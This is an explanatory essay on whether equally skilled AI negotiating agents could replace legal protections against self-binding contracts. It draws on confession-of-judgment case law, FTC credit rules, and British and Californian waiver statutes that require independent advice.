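# Would equally skilled AI negotiators make limits on self-binding contracts unnecessary?

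## The protections and the argument that AI negotiators could replace them

Courts enforce most bargains that adults make, even foolish ones. They treat differently a small group of promises in which people give up their own future freedom or legal rights. Making such a promise is called self-binding. An anti-self-binding protection is a legal rule that makes some of these promises void, unenforceable or revocable, even if the person made them freely.

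American law limits self-binding contracts in several ways, and many other legal systems have similar rules. People cannot sell themselves into servitude, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude and a worker's earlier consent does not make forced labour lawful. A borrower cannot give up in advance the right to a bankruptcy discharge, the court order that wipes out most old debts. A judge will not order an employee to keep working, although an employee who walks out may owe damages. Statutes also void many agreements to give up particular legal rights, so a worker who signs away the federal minimum wage can still sue for it.

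Lawyers and philosophers have defended these rules in several ways, and one of the more intuitive defences concerns unequal bargaining. A tired borrower who faces an experienced lender with a lawyer-drafted form may sign a ruinous contract. An advanced AI on the lender's side would increase the lender's advantage, but the borrower could have an AI too. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes Muse, a free assistant from Meta that negotiates deals, completes transactions and makes phone calls for its user. If both sides had equally skilled negotiators, the borrower might no longer need the law's protection.

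A delegate is an AI system that negotiates for a person or organisation, the client, and may be able to commit the client to a deal. The counterpart is the other party or its delegate. American law already allows for delegates that can commit their clients. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the states, under which two electronic agents can form a contract that no human has looked at. They add that under such provisions the agreement may stand despite a delegate's mistake, in which case the client would have to seek compensation from the developer.

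### Bargaining skill and fallback

How well a party does in a negotiation depends on its bargaining skill and its fallback. Bargaining skill is the ability to use information, tactics and judgement to get a good deal from a given position. A fallback is what the party still has if the talks fail.

Economists often write the outcome as a simple sum. Say two parties can produce a total of T by agreeing, and their fallbacks are worth a and b. Agreement then creates a gain of T − a − b, and the first party ends up with

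a + s(T − a − b)

where s is the share of the gain that this party captures. Skill works on s. Matched skill is the condition in which the delegates on both sides have equal bargaining skill, and the usual simplification is that each then captures half.

Suppose a worker and a firm can together produce 100. Without a deal, the firm would make 60 and the worker would have 10, so the gain from a deal is 30. If the firm's negotiator is much better and takes nine-tenths of that gain, the worker gets 13. Equally skilled delegates would split the gain evenly, leaving the worker with 25 and the firm with 75. Now suppose there are no delegates, but the worker has a second job offer worth 30. The gain from a deal falls to 10, and the worker captures only a tenth of it but still ends up with 31. In this example, the second offer helps the worker more than equally skilled delegates would.

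Skill and fallback overlap a little, because a good delegate will look for other offers, and finding one improves the client's fallback. But the delegate cannot find offers that do not exist, or pay the client's rent while the client waits for an offer.

### The replacement argument

The case for dropping the protections has no standard published statement. Its parts lie scattered through old debates about freedom of contract and newer hopes for AI agents. Put together, they run roughly like this:

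1. Anti-self-binding protections exist because better bargainers talk some people into promises that harm them.
2. If every party has a delegate of matched skill, nobody gets talked into such promises.
3. The protections have a cost, since they stop people from making binding commitments that would benefit them.
4. So once delegates are matched, the protections lose their justification and only the cost remains.

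Equally skilled AI negotiators would make the protections unnecessary only if unequal bargaining were the sole serious reason for them, or close to it. If it is one of several reasons, such negotiators weaken the case for a given protection, but someone still has to check whether the remaining reasons outweigh its drawbacks.

A rule that voids a promise also prevents the promisor from making it credible, a drawback most people underrate. Sometimes the promisor wants to offer that credibility in exchange for better terms. Suppose a lender with no other expenses and no profit advances 1,000 for a year to each of ten borrowers, one of whom will go bankrupt. If the lender recovers nothing from that borrower, the other nine must each pay about 111 in interest. If the borrowers could waive discharge, and the lender could then collect 600 from the bankrupt one, the interest would drop to about 44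 each.

Nine borrowers save about 67 each, or 600 in total, but the tenth loses 600, so there is no net gain. The waiver in this example works like cancelling an insurance policy and getting the premium back. A waiver produces a real gain when it changes what the lender knows or how the borrower behaves. A borrower may know that she is a better risk than the lender can tell, and have no other way to prove it. Or failure may depend partly on her choices, so that she works harder to repay if she cannot walk away, fewer loans go bad, and both sides have more to share. In these cases a ban hurts a competent person who understood the deal and wanted it, and a skilled delegate might well have advised her to take it.

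Writers on credit and marriage have taken such commitments seriously. In *Rethinking the Regulation of Coercive Creditor Remedies*, Scott groups repossession with wage assignments and confessions of judgment as remedies that lender and borrower create by contract. He distinguishes these from the plainly deceptive practices that often accompany a fast-growing industry. *Personalizing the Marriage Contract* cites Amy Wax's view that an agreement binding both spouses before the wedding could protect the weaker one from pressure for concessions later, when the other's bargaining position has improved.

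How much commitment a protection destroys also depends on its form. A promise of lifelong servitude has no legal force, but a promise to work for two years keeps some, because the employer can claim damages if the employee leaves. The complaint about lost commitment is therefore stronger against the bankruptcy rule than against the rule on personal service.

There is decent evidence that unequal skill costs people money and that software can win some of it back. *Consumer Agents*, a 2026 law review article by Van Loo, collects much of this evidence. It cites research in which Medicare recipients paid roughly 30% more for prescriptions only because they had picked the wrong plan. Van Loo and his co-authors also built an online shop, gave participants real money, and used drip pricing (fees that appear late in the checkout) to make them overpay for gift cards. The harshest version made participants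 overpay by about 13%. A digital assistant that offered advice and a link to a better deal cut the average overcharge by about half.

Those results are preliminary, and they concern prices. Overpaying for a gift card is a one-time loss, whereas a borrower who waives her right to discharge debts in bankruptcy restricts what she can do for years. The experiment supports the idea that help narrows a gap in skill, but half of the gap remained even in a gift card sale.

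### Whether unequal bargaining was ever the main reason

The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy disputed the opening premise in 1982. He argued that distributive and paternalist motives explain compulsory terms, which parties cannot contract out of, far better than any wish to correct unequal bargaining power. If he is right, equally skilled AI negotiators would remove a reason for these terms that was never the main one.

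There is something to it. A rule that strikes out one harsh term leaves the stronger bargainer free to take the same advantage through the price. A legislator who mainly wanted to correct lopsided bargains would find this an odd tool. The best reply is that people misjudge some terms much more badly than they misjudge prices, and that rights which matter only after a disaster, such as bankruptcy discharge, are the likeliest to go too cheaply. That reply rescues part of the premise, and a delegate that made its client think about the disaster would help with exactly this problem. But it explains only why someone might sell a right for too little. Defenders of the protections have other reasons for stopping a sale at a good price:

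- Fallbacks can stay unequal however good the delegates are, so a person with nothing to fall back on may sensibly accept terms that nobody with an alternative would touch.
- The person who makes a promise and the person who lives under it ten years later may want different things, and the later self had no delegate in the negotiation.
- Some self-binding harms people outside the deal, such as a debtor's children, the other creditors, or the public that supports a debtor who cannot support himself.
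- Where courts enforce a waiver, refusing it starts to look like a confession of bad risk, so applicants compete by signing and may all end up without the right and with little to show for it.
- Clients and delegates both make mistakes, and a right that nobody can sign away works as insurance against them, the more so if many delegates have a shared weakness, a flaw in common that makes them fail together.

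Most of these reasons would remain if bargaining skill were equal. The exception is error, because better delegates would make fewer mistakes, though two equally skilled delegates can both be wrong about the same thing.

The point about later selves has the most developed theory behind it. In *Specific Performance*, Dagan and Heller treat every contract as an exercise of power by a present self over a future one, which therefore needs justification. They use this to explain why common-law courts usually award a disappointed party money and seldom order the promisor to perform, since having to pay compensation restricts the later self less. Equally skilled AI negotiators don't settle whether that power is justified, because even an excellent negotiator serves the present self who instructs it.

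### Paternalism and the refusal to assist

Many readers will suspect that a protection that overrides an informed adult's choice is paternalist, and that this counts against it. *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* (Spector 2006) uses the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's definition, under which A treats B paternalistically when A puts A's own judgement or action in place of B's, on a matter that is B's to control, because A thinks A's judgement is likely to be better. Omissions can qualify, so a court acts paternalistically if it declines to enforce a contract because it thinks the promisor chose badly, even though it has used no force against anyone.

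Anthony Kronman's "Paternalism and the Law of Contracts" (1983) remains the standard attempt to sort the protections by their reasons, and he found no single principle behind them. He explained some compulsory terms, such as warranties that a buyer or tenant cannot waive, by efficiency or fair distribution, which need not involve any view about the protected person's judgement. He explained cooling-off periods by the poor judgement people show in the heat of the moment. He explained the rules against self-enslavement and against forcing an employee to perform by regret, because people's goals change and a person locked into serving goals he has come to reject can lose his self-respect. The last two explanations are both paternalist, but they differ in whether a calm and capable delegate could help. Such a delegate could supply the judgement that people lack in the heat of the moment, whereas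 regret over changed goals can follow even a perfectly negotiated contract.

Only some of the reasons for these limits are paternalist. Protecting the later self is paternalist, or at least looks that way to the present self who wants to sign, and so is insuring people against their own errors. Protecting third parties is not paternalist. Even John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* is the usual text against paternalism, allowed the state to act to prevent harm to others. He also refused to extend freedom of contract to selling oneself as a slave. Stopping applicants from competing to waive their protections is not paternalist either, since every applicant may prefer a world in which nobody can be asked to sign. Rules that respond to unequal fallbacks are mostly about distribution.

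Shiffrin offers a different kind of reason, one that bears directly on matched delegates. She writes about unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. When a court enforces a contract, it lends public power to the party who wants performance. According to Spector, she thinks a judge may refuse that help out of concern for the state's own conduct, without claiming to know the promisor's interests better than the promisor does. She compares this to a person who won't buy cigarettes for a friend who smokes because he doesn't want to contribute to the harm, even if he has no plan to make the friend quit and knows that somebody else will buy them.

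She objects to exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of another party and can happen even when that party gains from the deal and consents to it. She deliberately assumes that the contracts are voluntary and made by responsible people with sufficient information. These assumptions already cover most of what equally skilled AI negotiators would provide, so if her argument works at all, it works in a world where everyone has an excellent negotiator.

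Spector thinks it fails, and his objection is the best philosophical support for the replacement argument. Lawyers distinguish procedural unconscionability, which concerns how the parties reached the contract (surprise, monopoly power, no real bargaining), from substantive unconscionability, which concerns the terms. Spector argues that, except under special conditions, free and informed consent removes the unfairness from a transaction. Harsh terms can still serve in court as evidence of a flawed process, but he rejects unfair terms as an independent ground for unconscionability. Someone who agrees with him and believes that equally skilled AI negotiators would fix the process has little reason to keep the doctrine, while someone who agrees with Shiffrin can welcome the negotiators and still keep it.

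Neither position settles the whole question, because both concern unfairness. Shiffrin's reason gives a court no ground for refusing a fair waiver. The borrower who took good advice and gave up discharge for a properly priced reduction in interest is hard to describe as exploited. Anyone who wants to keep the bankruptcy rule in her case needs another reason, such as the interests of her later self or of third parties. Servitude is different, because it is hard to imagine a price that would make it fair.

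### What writers on AI agents actually propose

Several recent authors want consumers to have AI agents, but none of the main ones argues that these agents could replace the protections.

Van Loo is the most enthusiastic of the legal scholars about AI agents. He argues that American consumer law has concentrated on policing sellers and neglected the third parties who might help buyers. He wants legislators to stop large companies from blocking such helpers, as Amazon has done with AI shopping agents, and he would hold some agents to a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of loyalty to the client. He thinks direct regulation on its own would either fall short or require extreme government intervention. Yet he writes that regulating harms to consumers directly "still would be necessary", and he treats it as one of the options policymakers should choose from. The agents he describes would compare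 prices, find loans and filter social media feeds. He does not discuss whether they should be able to sell their clients' unwaivable rights.

Economists have approached the subject through Ronald Coase's observation that if bargaining cost nothing, people could trade their way to an efficient use of rights, whoever held them at the start. Séb Krier's essay "Coasean Bargaining at Scale" (2025) suggests that personal AI agents could make such trades practical for everyday conflicts that people now leave to blanket rules. The essay is probably the closest anyone has come in print to proposing that negotiation replace regulation, though Krier keeps a layer of law above the agents that they cannot bargain away. In "The Coasean Singularity?" (2025), Peyman Shahidi and co-authors expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to create new problems such as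 congestion. They treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

Coase's reasoning supports the replacement argument less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Easier bargaining helps people trade the rights they are allowed to trade, but an anti-self-binding protection bars them from trading a right, usually for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to bargain. An efficient trade can also leave a person with weak alternatives to a deal about as poor as before.

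Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, and Carter, a student there, are more guarded. Writing about privacy, they imagine an agent that interviews its user about what she will accept and then rejects website terms that go further. They call this a "second-best response" and say that strong government regulation of data may well be the "first-best" one. They support agents partly because they think American politics makes such regulation exceedingly unlikely at the federal level.

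Pasquale and Carter foresee two ways in which agents could disappoint. First, companies that depend on data could build and promote their own agents, which would play down the risks of bad terms. Such an agent might negotiate brilliantly and still fail to provide independent advice, meaning advice from someone who owes duties to the client and has no tie to the other party. The remedies they consider include licensing, fiduciary duties and publicly funded agents. Second, even perfectly loyal agents could lead to bad outcomes. For example, a bank might offer each customer a small one-time discount for permission to track her activity in other apps. Each customer may be right to accept, but once enough of them have, the bank can learn about the lives of all its customers, which is worth far more than the discounts it paid. Pasquale and Carter suggest that some forms of control over one's data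 should perhaps be inalienable, and they tentatively propose a rule that would pay people about two-thirds of their data's value.

One of their smaller proposals would forbid a company to cut off an existing customer who refuses new terms. An agent that can only say no is of limited use if refusing means the customer loses the service. The rule would let the customer keep the service after refusing, so here the agent needs a legal protection to do its job.

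*Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, by Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher in The Regulatory Review, argues that AI shopping agents call for additional rules, although its premise could also have supported repeal. Consumer law assumes that a human being is deliberating somewhere in the transaction, and shopping agents may make that false. A nutrition label, for example, does little for software. Bartholomew and Becher propose standard disclosures, verified by outside auditors, of how an agent ranks products. Consumers would also get a right to move their profiles to a rival service and an off button for purchases with personal or political meaning. Bartholomew and Becher also worry that an agent trained on a person's past purchases will keep that person's tastes from changing. This is a mild, commercial version of the problem of later selves, caused partly by the agent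 itself.

Congress has given the weaker side a better negotiator before, by supporting labour unions in the 1930s. Van Loo notes that this strengthened third-party help for workers and wishes Congress had done something similar for consumers. Congress also set a federal minimum wage in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, three years after it guaranteed the right to bargain collectively. The minimum wage covers union members too, and their union cannot bargain it away, which suggests it was more than a stopgap for workers whom unions did not reach.

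## Confession-of-judgment clauses enforced against a debtor with lawyers

American courts have enforced at least one severe waiver partly because the debtor had good lawyers. In a confession-of-judgment clause, also known as a cognovit, a debtor agrees in advance that the creditor may obtain a court judgment for the debt without notice or a hearing. In an ordinary lawsuit the creditor files a complaint, the debtor receives a copy, and the debtor can dispute the claim before a judge decides anything. With the clause, events usually go like this:

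1. The debtor signs a loan note that authorises a lawyer of the creditor's choosing to appear in court on the debtor's behalf.
2. The debtor misses a payment, and the creditor takes the note to court. Some clauses let the creditor do this even before a default.
3. The lawyer, whom the debtor may never have met, admits that the debtor owes the money.
4. The court enters judgment, which the creditor can use to seize and sell the debtor's property.
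5. The debtor finds out afterwards and can ask the court to reopen the case, but has to offer a defence first.

Creditors like the clause because it spares them the delay and expense of a lawsuit, but it has long had a bad reputation. In 1824 the chief justice of New Jersey called it "the loosest way of binding a man's property" that any civilised country had devised.

### The refrigeration debt

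The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972). Overmyer was a warehousing group whose lawyer said it had built 180 warehouses in thirty states within three years. In 1966 it hired Frick to build and install a refrigeration system in a warehouse in Toledo, Ohio, for $223,000. By the end of September Overmyer was about $120,000 behind, and in October Frick stopped work. Frick said it would accept $35,000 in cash and notes containing a confession clause for the rest. Frick also filed three mechanic's liens, claims a builder can register against a property when the owner has not paid for the work.

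The companies first settled without the clause. In February 1967 Overmyer paid 10% of the balance in cash and signed an ordinary note for the rest. Frick finished the job, and Overmyer confirmed in writing that the system was satisfactory. Then Overmyer asked for more time to pay and for the release of the liens. Lawyers for both companies took part in these talks, which produced a second note in June.

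| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | $174,627.90 | $130,997 |
| Monthly payments | 12 of $15,498.23 | 21 of $6,891.85 |
| Interest rate | 6.5% | 6% |
| Frick's liens in Toledo | Kept, but unenforced while Overmyer paid | Released |
| Second mortgages for Frick | None | On property in Tampa and Louisville |
| Confession clause | No | Yes |

Overmyer stopped paying in June 1968. It claimed that Frick had breached the original contract and sued in a federal court in New York for more than $170,000, but the judge saw no likelihood that it would win. In July Frick used the clause. An Ohio lawyer who had never communicated with Overmyer appeared on its behalf and admitted the debt, and the court entered judgment for $62,370 plus interest. The clerk mailed notice to Overmyer four days later. Overmyer asked the Ohio court to set the judgment aside, and the court refused after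 a hearing.

All seven participating justices upheld the judgment. Earlier decisions had already allowed people to waive notice and a hearing in civil cases. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that Overmyer deserved the strict test used for criminal defendants, under which a waiver must be voluntary, knowing and intelligent, and found that the waiver passed. Overmyer did not claim that it or its lawyers had misunderstood the clause, and Frick had not insisted on one in their earlier dealings. Overmyer had also received real benefits in return, and the justices thought the release of the liens particularly important. The waiver was valid even though Overmyer could not foresee exactly how Frick would use the clause.

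This decision is the best legal precedent for the replacement argument. The Court enforced a harsh waiver of the constitutional right to notice and a hearing, largely because capable people on both sides had bargained over it. If lawyers can make such a waiver enforceable against a warehouse company, perhaps an AI delegate as skilled as the lender's negotiator could make one enforceable against a borrower who cannot afford a lawyer. The Court's reasoning depended on what the debtor understood and what it received, and a good delegate could explain the clause and negotiate something in return.

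The comparison is weaker because Overmyer gave up a hearing about a debt that already existed, for work it had accepted, and both sides knew the amount. Someone who signs the same clause when ordering a carpet gives up a hearing before the carpet arrives, when no delegate, however skilled, can tell her whether it will be defective.

Overmyer could still ask the Ohio court to reopen the judgment, and it could pursue its own claim against Frick elsewhere. Justice Douglas wrote separately that, to reopen a judgment, an Ohio debtor needed only enough evidence to put its defence before a jury. The clause let Frick get its judgment first and left Overmyer to contest it. That is a serious disadvantage, but a smaller loss than permanently giving up the right to discharge debts in bankruptcy.

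Overmyer was also a company. A company that signs a bad contract may lose its property and close, but it has no later self to protect.

The Court warned that the result might differ if the debtor had signed a contract of adhesion (a standard form offered take-it-or-leave-it), if bargaining power were very unequal, or if the debtor received nothing for the clause. Matched delegates would solve only some of these problems. A borrower with an excellent delegate but only one willing lender still has little bargaining power, because her alternatives are poor. The lender may also refuse to negotiate its form with any delegate. But Overmyer was short of money and behind on its payments when it asked for the second note, and the justices still saw no unequal bargaining power. Financial pressure alone evidently was not enough to undo the waiver, at least for a large company that had previously settled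 without the clause.

### Consumers and the federal ban

The same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Swarb v. Lennox* (1972), which involved very different debtors, a group of Pennsylvanians who wanted the state's confession procedure struck down. One was a postal clerk earning $6,100 a year who had agreed to buy a $1,300 carpet from a door-to-door salesman. The debtors also relied on a 1968 study by the sociologist David Caplovitz, which included 245 people in Philadelphia with confessed judgments against them. Only 30% had graduated from high school, and only 14% knew that their contracts contained the clause.

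The lower court had found that such debtors had not knowingly waived anything. It barred confessed judgments against people who earned less than $10,000 and had signed consumer credit or lease contracts, unless someone showed that the debtor had understood the clause and accepted it voluntarily. The proof required would depend on the debtor, so an affidavit that the debtor was a lawyer might be enough, but more might be needed for someone who had not finished high school.

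The Supreme Court then affirmed the lower court's decision, but it did not rule that the clause fails against weak bargainers. Only the debtors had appealed, and they wanted Pennsylvania's rules declared invalid for everyone. That claim failed under the Overmyer decision because some debtors plainly could make a valid waiver. The Court left the lower court's protection in place without endorsing the reasons for it. The justices admitted to some discomfort about the case and said that legislatures should deal with problems of this kind. *Recent Developments* (Vanderbilt Law Review, 1972) argued that the two decisions exposed a fundamental inconsistency in how courts defined the right to due process.

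Twelve years later, a federal agency banned confession clauses in most consumer credit. The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule; Credit Practices* (1984) forbids finance companies and retailers to take such a clause from a consumer. The ban applies even if the consumer understood the clause or had a lawyer, whereas the lower court in Philadelphia had asked whether the individual debtor understood it.

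Its main explanation was that the credit market gave borrowers little chance to avoid the clause. Lenders would negotiate the interest rate or the size of payments but never the standard wording about what happens after a default. Borrowers also could not easily shop around for a contract without the clause. If 80% of lenders use it, a borrower who examines three contracts has a 51% chance of finding it in all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Since most borrowers do not default, they sensibly spend their effort comparing interest rates.

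AI delegates could remove many of these obstacles. A delegate could compare a hundred contracts, recognise a cognovit clause whatever it was called, and examine the default terms as carefully as the price. Even delegates only fairly good at negotiating might help a great deal, because much of the problem is reading the contract.

Another of the Federal Trade Commission's reasons would still apply if borrowers were better informed. A lender that dropped the clause would attract the borrowers most likely to default, since they have the most to gain from gentler terms, a problem economists call adverse selection. The agency rejected a rule requiring plain-English explanations partly because it expected better-informed borrowers to make this problem worse. It also noted that a borrower who asks about the lender's remedies may make the lender hesitate to grant the loan. A delegate's request to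 strike the clause could likewise suggest that its client is a bad risk, especially if delegates know their clients well and ask only when default is likely.

The agency also concluded that the clause did more harm than good. In a study of Chicago courts, 377 of the 1,774 confessed judgments filed during two weeks in 1960 were invalid. Lenders predicted that a ban would make credit scarcer or more expensive, but a national commission on consumer finance had found no significant effect in states that restricted the clause. A researcher at Purdue University disputed that finding. One survey suggested that as many as 91% of debtors sued in the ordinary way never appeared to defend themselves. If so, a ban would cost lenders little, but most debtors would not use the hearing it preserved.

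This evidence is uneven. Some of it came from legal aid lawyers, who mostly see cases that have gone wrong, and nobody had good figures on how often lenders used the clause nationally. It reasonably supports banning the clause in the consumer market of the time, but it is much less informative about borrowers with capable representation, because hardly any borrowers in that market were represented.

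The ban allows a confession signed after the creditor has sued. By then the debtor has notice of the suit and can see the claim, information that a lawyer could not have provided at the outset, so the agency was willing to assume that the choice was informed. Overmyer signed after it knew the debt but before the later lawsuit began. A consumer who renegotiated a loan on similar terms could not give a finance company the clause, even with equally good lawyers.

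A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1985, and the Federal Trade Commission kept it unchanged after a review in 1995. Its text, published as *Credit Practices* (1984) in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, was still in force in June 2026. The rule protects only people who borrow or buy for personal, family or household use, and it does not directly bind banks, which other regulators oversee.

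### Small businesses, New York and California

A restaurant owner who borrows to repair an oven therefore falls outside the federal ban. Many such owners have turned to merchant cash advances, in which a funder pays a business a lump sum in exchange for a larger amount from its future sales, often collected daily. Funders commonly made the owner sign a confession of judgment before releasing any money. "Sign Here to Lose Everything" (2018), by the Bloomberg reporters Zachary Mider and Zeke Faux, describes how funders used New York courts to obtain thousands of judgments, many against businesses in other states.

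Legally, these were commercial debtors like Overmyer, but their position was often closer to the postal clerk's, since they needed money quickly and signed a standard form without a lawyer. Assuming that companies can look after themselves is a crude way to identify equal bargainers. A test based on whether the debtor was actually represented would be better, and AI delegates might one day make representation cheap enough for a restaurant.

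In June 2019 the Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that New York's governor had advocated writing the federal consumer ban into state law, but the change enacted that August instead restricted where creditors could file. A creditor may now enter a confessed judgment only in a New York county where the debtor resided when signing or resides at the time of filing, which keeps most out-of-state debtors out of the system. The restriction therefore protects a Texas company with excellent lawyers from a confessed judgment in New York, while a Brooklyn bakery with no lawyer can still agree to one.

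Companies can still agree to these clauses in several other states, including Pennsylvania and Ohio. California used to allow them too, on a condition close to the one assumed in the replacement argument. Under the old law, reproduced in Justia's *Confession Of Judgment Without Action* (2007), a court could enter a confessed judgment only if a lawyer independently representing the debtor certified in writing that he or she had examined the proposed judgment and advised the debtor about the rights at stake. In 1984 the Federal Trade Commission singled out California's procedure as an exception among similar state laws because it was designed to ensure an intelligent waiver.

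California abandoned that procedure when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 688* (2022) ended confessed judgments for both companies and consumers. Under the current text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1132* (2026), these judgments are unenforceable unless the creditor obtained or entered them before 1 January 2023. A debtor in Overmyer's position could no longer make the waiver in a California court, even with a certificate from its own lawyer.

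The repeal is some evidence against the view that good advice makes bans unnecessary, although it does not prove that the lawyers' advice had failed. A legislature might abolish a procedure because few people need it, or because checking every certificate costs more than the procedure is worth. The repeal also took away something debtors could offer when renegotiating. *The Implications of California's Departure From Judgments by Confession* (Pezold and Still, 2023) points out that creditors lost a valuable tool for repayment and settlement agreements. Overmyer had used the clause to help obtain smaller payments and the release of three liens, and a debtor who cannot offer it may have to put up more property instead.

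## Employment and marriage waivers that require independent advice

California no longer accepts a lawyer's certificate as a reason to enforce a confessed judgment, but several other laws still let people give up a protected right if they have had proper advice. These laws cover claims against employers, the choice of court in employment disputes, and financial support after a divorce. They support the replacement argument because legislators accepted that a person with a good adviser needs less protection. They also specify who can act as the adviser and what the adviser must do, and an AI delegate in that role would presumably have to meet similar conditions.

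### Claims against a British employer

A worker in Great Britain generally cannot make a binding promise not to sue an employer. Section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any clause that limits rights under the Act, such as protection against unfair dismissal, or that stops someone from bringing a claim under it before an employment tribunal. A worker who accepts £5,000 in return for promising not to sue can still bring the claim.

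The usual way round this is a settlement agreement, which has to meet several conditions:

- The agreement is in writing and concerns particular proceedings, so a general promise never to sue will not do.
- The worker has received advice from a "relevant independent adviser" on what the agreement means, and especially on how it affects access to a tribunal.
- The adviser has insurance or a professional indemnity that covers a claim by the worker for any loss the advice causes.
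- The agreement identifies the adviser and states that it meets the conditions.

Lawyers qualify as advisers. Trade union officials and members, and people who work at advice centres, also qualify if the union or centre has certified in writing that they are competent. Ministers can add other kinds of person by order. Anyone who works for the employer or acts for it in the matter is disqualified, and an adviser from an advice centre must not charge the worker.

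Section 203 ensures that the worker has heard an explanation from someone independent and can sue that person if the explanation was wrong. The adviser does not have to negotiate or say whether the sum is fair, so a worker could meet every condition and still accept half of what a better negotiator would have won. Equal negotiating skill would therefore add something the Act leaves out, but it would not supply the adviser's independence or insurance. The worker needs no adviser if a public conciliation officer has taken action in the dispute, so British law sometimes accepts a neutral official in place of someone on the worker's side.

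Parliament has chosen a stricter approach to clauses that silence workers. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a new section 202A, which will void any agreement between employer and worker that stops the worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination covered by the Act, or about how the employer responded, according to the UK government's *Make Work Pay consultation on misuse of NDAs*. Ministers plan to allow "excepted agreements" because they accept that some workers want confidentiality themselves, as their statement in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains. Besides independent legal advice, these agreements would require the worker's informed consent in writing and a cooling-off period, according to DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act*, a law firm's summary of the plans. The worker could still talk to certain people, such as a lawyer or doctor,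 under the plans described in the UK government's *Non-disclosure agreements factsheet*. The consultation closed in July 2026, and Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gives September 2027 as the starting date.

There is a good reason to limit agreements to stay silent more strictly than agreements about money. An unfair dismissal settlement mostly affects the two parties who sign it, but if a worker agrees to keep quiet about a harasser, the next person in the job, who had no delegate in the negotiation, may suffer for it.

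### Age-discrimination claims in the United States

American federal law relies less on the adviser and more on time and information. Under the age-discrimination statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 29—Labor* (2023), a worker's waiver of a claim counts only if it is knowing and voluntary. In 1990 Congress added a list of minimum requirements for meeting that test:

- The employer must advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer, but the worker does not have to follow the advice.
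- The worker gets at least 21 days to consider the agreement, or 45 if the employer is making the offer to a group, and then at least seven days to revoke it.
- The worker must receive something of value beyond what the employer already owed.
- In a group programme, the employer must disclose the job titles and ages of everyone eligible or selected, and the ages of people in the same job or unit whom it left out.
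- The worker keeps any claim that arises after signing.

If the parties dispute whether the waiver met these requirements, whoever relies on it has to prove that it did. A worker who settles a formal charge or a lawsuit gets a "reasonable" time to think instead of the fixed periods. A waiver cannot stop a worker from filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the statute, or from taking part in its investigations.

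A good delegate might make the written suggestion to see a lawyer unnecessary, but it could not replace the list of ages. Suppose a 58-year-old suspects that her employer is using a round of redundancies to get rid of older staff. The value of her claim depends on whom the employer kept, and only the employer has those records. Her delegate could be as skilled as the employer's and still not know what they contain. It could ask for them, but if the law did not require the employer to hand them over, the employer might refuse or demand something in return.

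The rule about later claims would also still be justified if negotiators were much more skilled, because nobody can put a sensible price on a claim about a demotion that has not happened yet.

### The choice of court in California

Section 925 of California's Labor Code fits the replacement argument better, because its protection ends completely when a lawyer represents the employee in the negotiation. Under the section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2026), an employer may not require someone who mainly lives and works in California to agree, as a condition of the job, to have disputes that arise in California decided in another state, or to give up the protection of Californian law for those disputes. An employee who has signed such a clause can void it. But the section does not apply if the employee is "in fact individually represented by legal counsel in negotiating"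 the clause.

The choice of court can matter a good deal. California has a strong public policy against non-compete clauses, which stop former employees from working for rivals. JD Supra's *California Labor Code Section 925* describes *NuVasive v. Miles*, in which a Delaware court ruled that section 925 could still support enforcing a non-compete. An employee who has a lawyer negotiate a clause about which state's law applies may thus lose a protection that California gives to colleagues without lawyers.

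The law firm Carter Ledyard thinks the lawyer has to take part in negotiating the agreement, and the exception probably does not cover a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It is less sure whether the exception covers an agreement that a lawyer reviews and approves without negotiating. If the firm is right, the exception depends on bargaining power as well as skill, and would mostly affect employees whom the employer badly wants to hire.

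Carter Ledyard also suggests that employers who want to rely on the exception consider offering to pay for the employee's lawyer. Doing this for every new hire would be expensive. If an AI delegate counted as legal counsel, an employer could give one to each warehouse worker at almost no cost and would have a strong motive to do so.

### Marriage contracts after the Bonds case

California tightened its rules on premarital agreements after *In re the Marriage of Susann Margreth Bonds and Barry Lamar Bonds* (2000), a California Supreme Court case about a woman who had signed one without a lawyer. Sun Bonds had grown up speaking Swedish, had worked as a waitress and bartender, and was unemployed. Barry Bonds was a professional baseball player with a salary of about $106,000. Both were 23. On 5 February 1988 they went to his lawyers' office in Phoenix and signed an agreement that neither would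 have any claim on what the other earned during the marriage. They flew to Las Vegas the same day and married the day after.

When the marriage ended, Sun testified that her English had been limited and that she had not understood the agreement. Barry's lawyers testified that they had explained it to her paragraph by paragraph and told her she could have her own lawyer, and that she had declined. The trial judge found their account more credible. An appeal court ordered a new trial, reasoning that judges should examine such an agreement strictly when only one side has a lawyer. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It treated the lack of a lawyer as one factor among several and upheld the finding that Sun had signed voluntarily.

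Arnold, in *Marriage of Facter*, describes the amendments that California's legislature passed in 2001 as a response to the decision. The rules on support appear in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code* (2025), and FindLaw (2026) has the current rules on whether someone signed voluntarily. Together they treat the parts of a premarital agreement very differently:

| Right given up | If the person had no lawyer | If the person had an independent lawyer |
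|---|---|---|
| Property and earnings | Enforceable if the person gave up having a lawyer in a separate document and received a written explanation | Enforceable |
| Support from the spouse | Unenforceable | Enforceable unless unconscionable when the time comes to enforce it |
| A child's right to support | The agreement cannot reduce it | The agreement cannot reduce it |

The enforceable agreements must also meet other conditions, such as being free of fraud and duress. Someone who signed voluntarily can still escape an agreement that was unconscionable when it was signed, but only if they also lacked proper information about the other party's finances.

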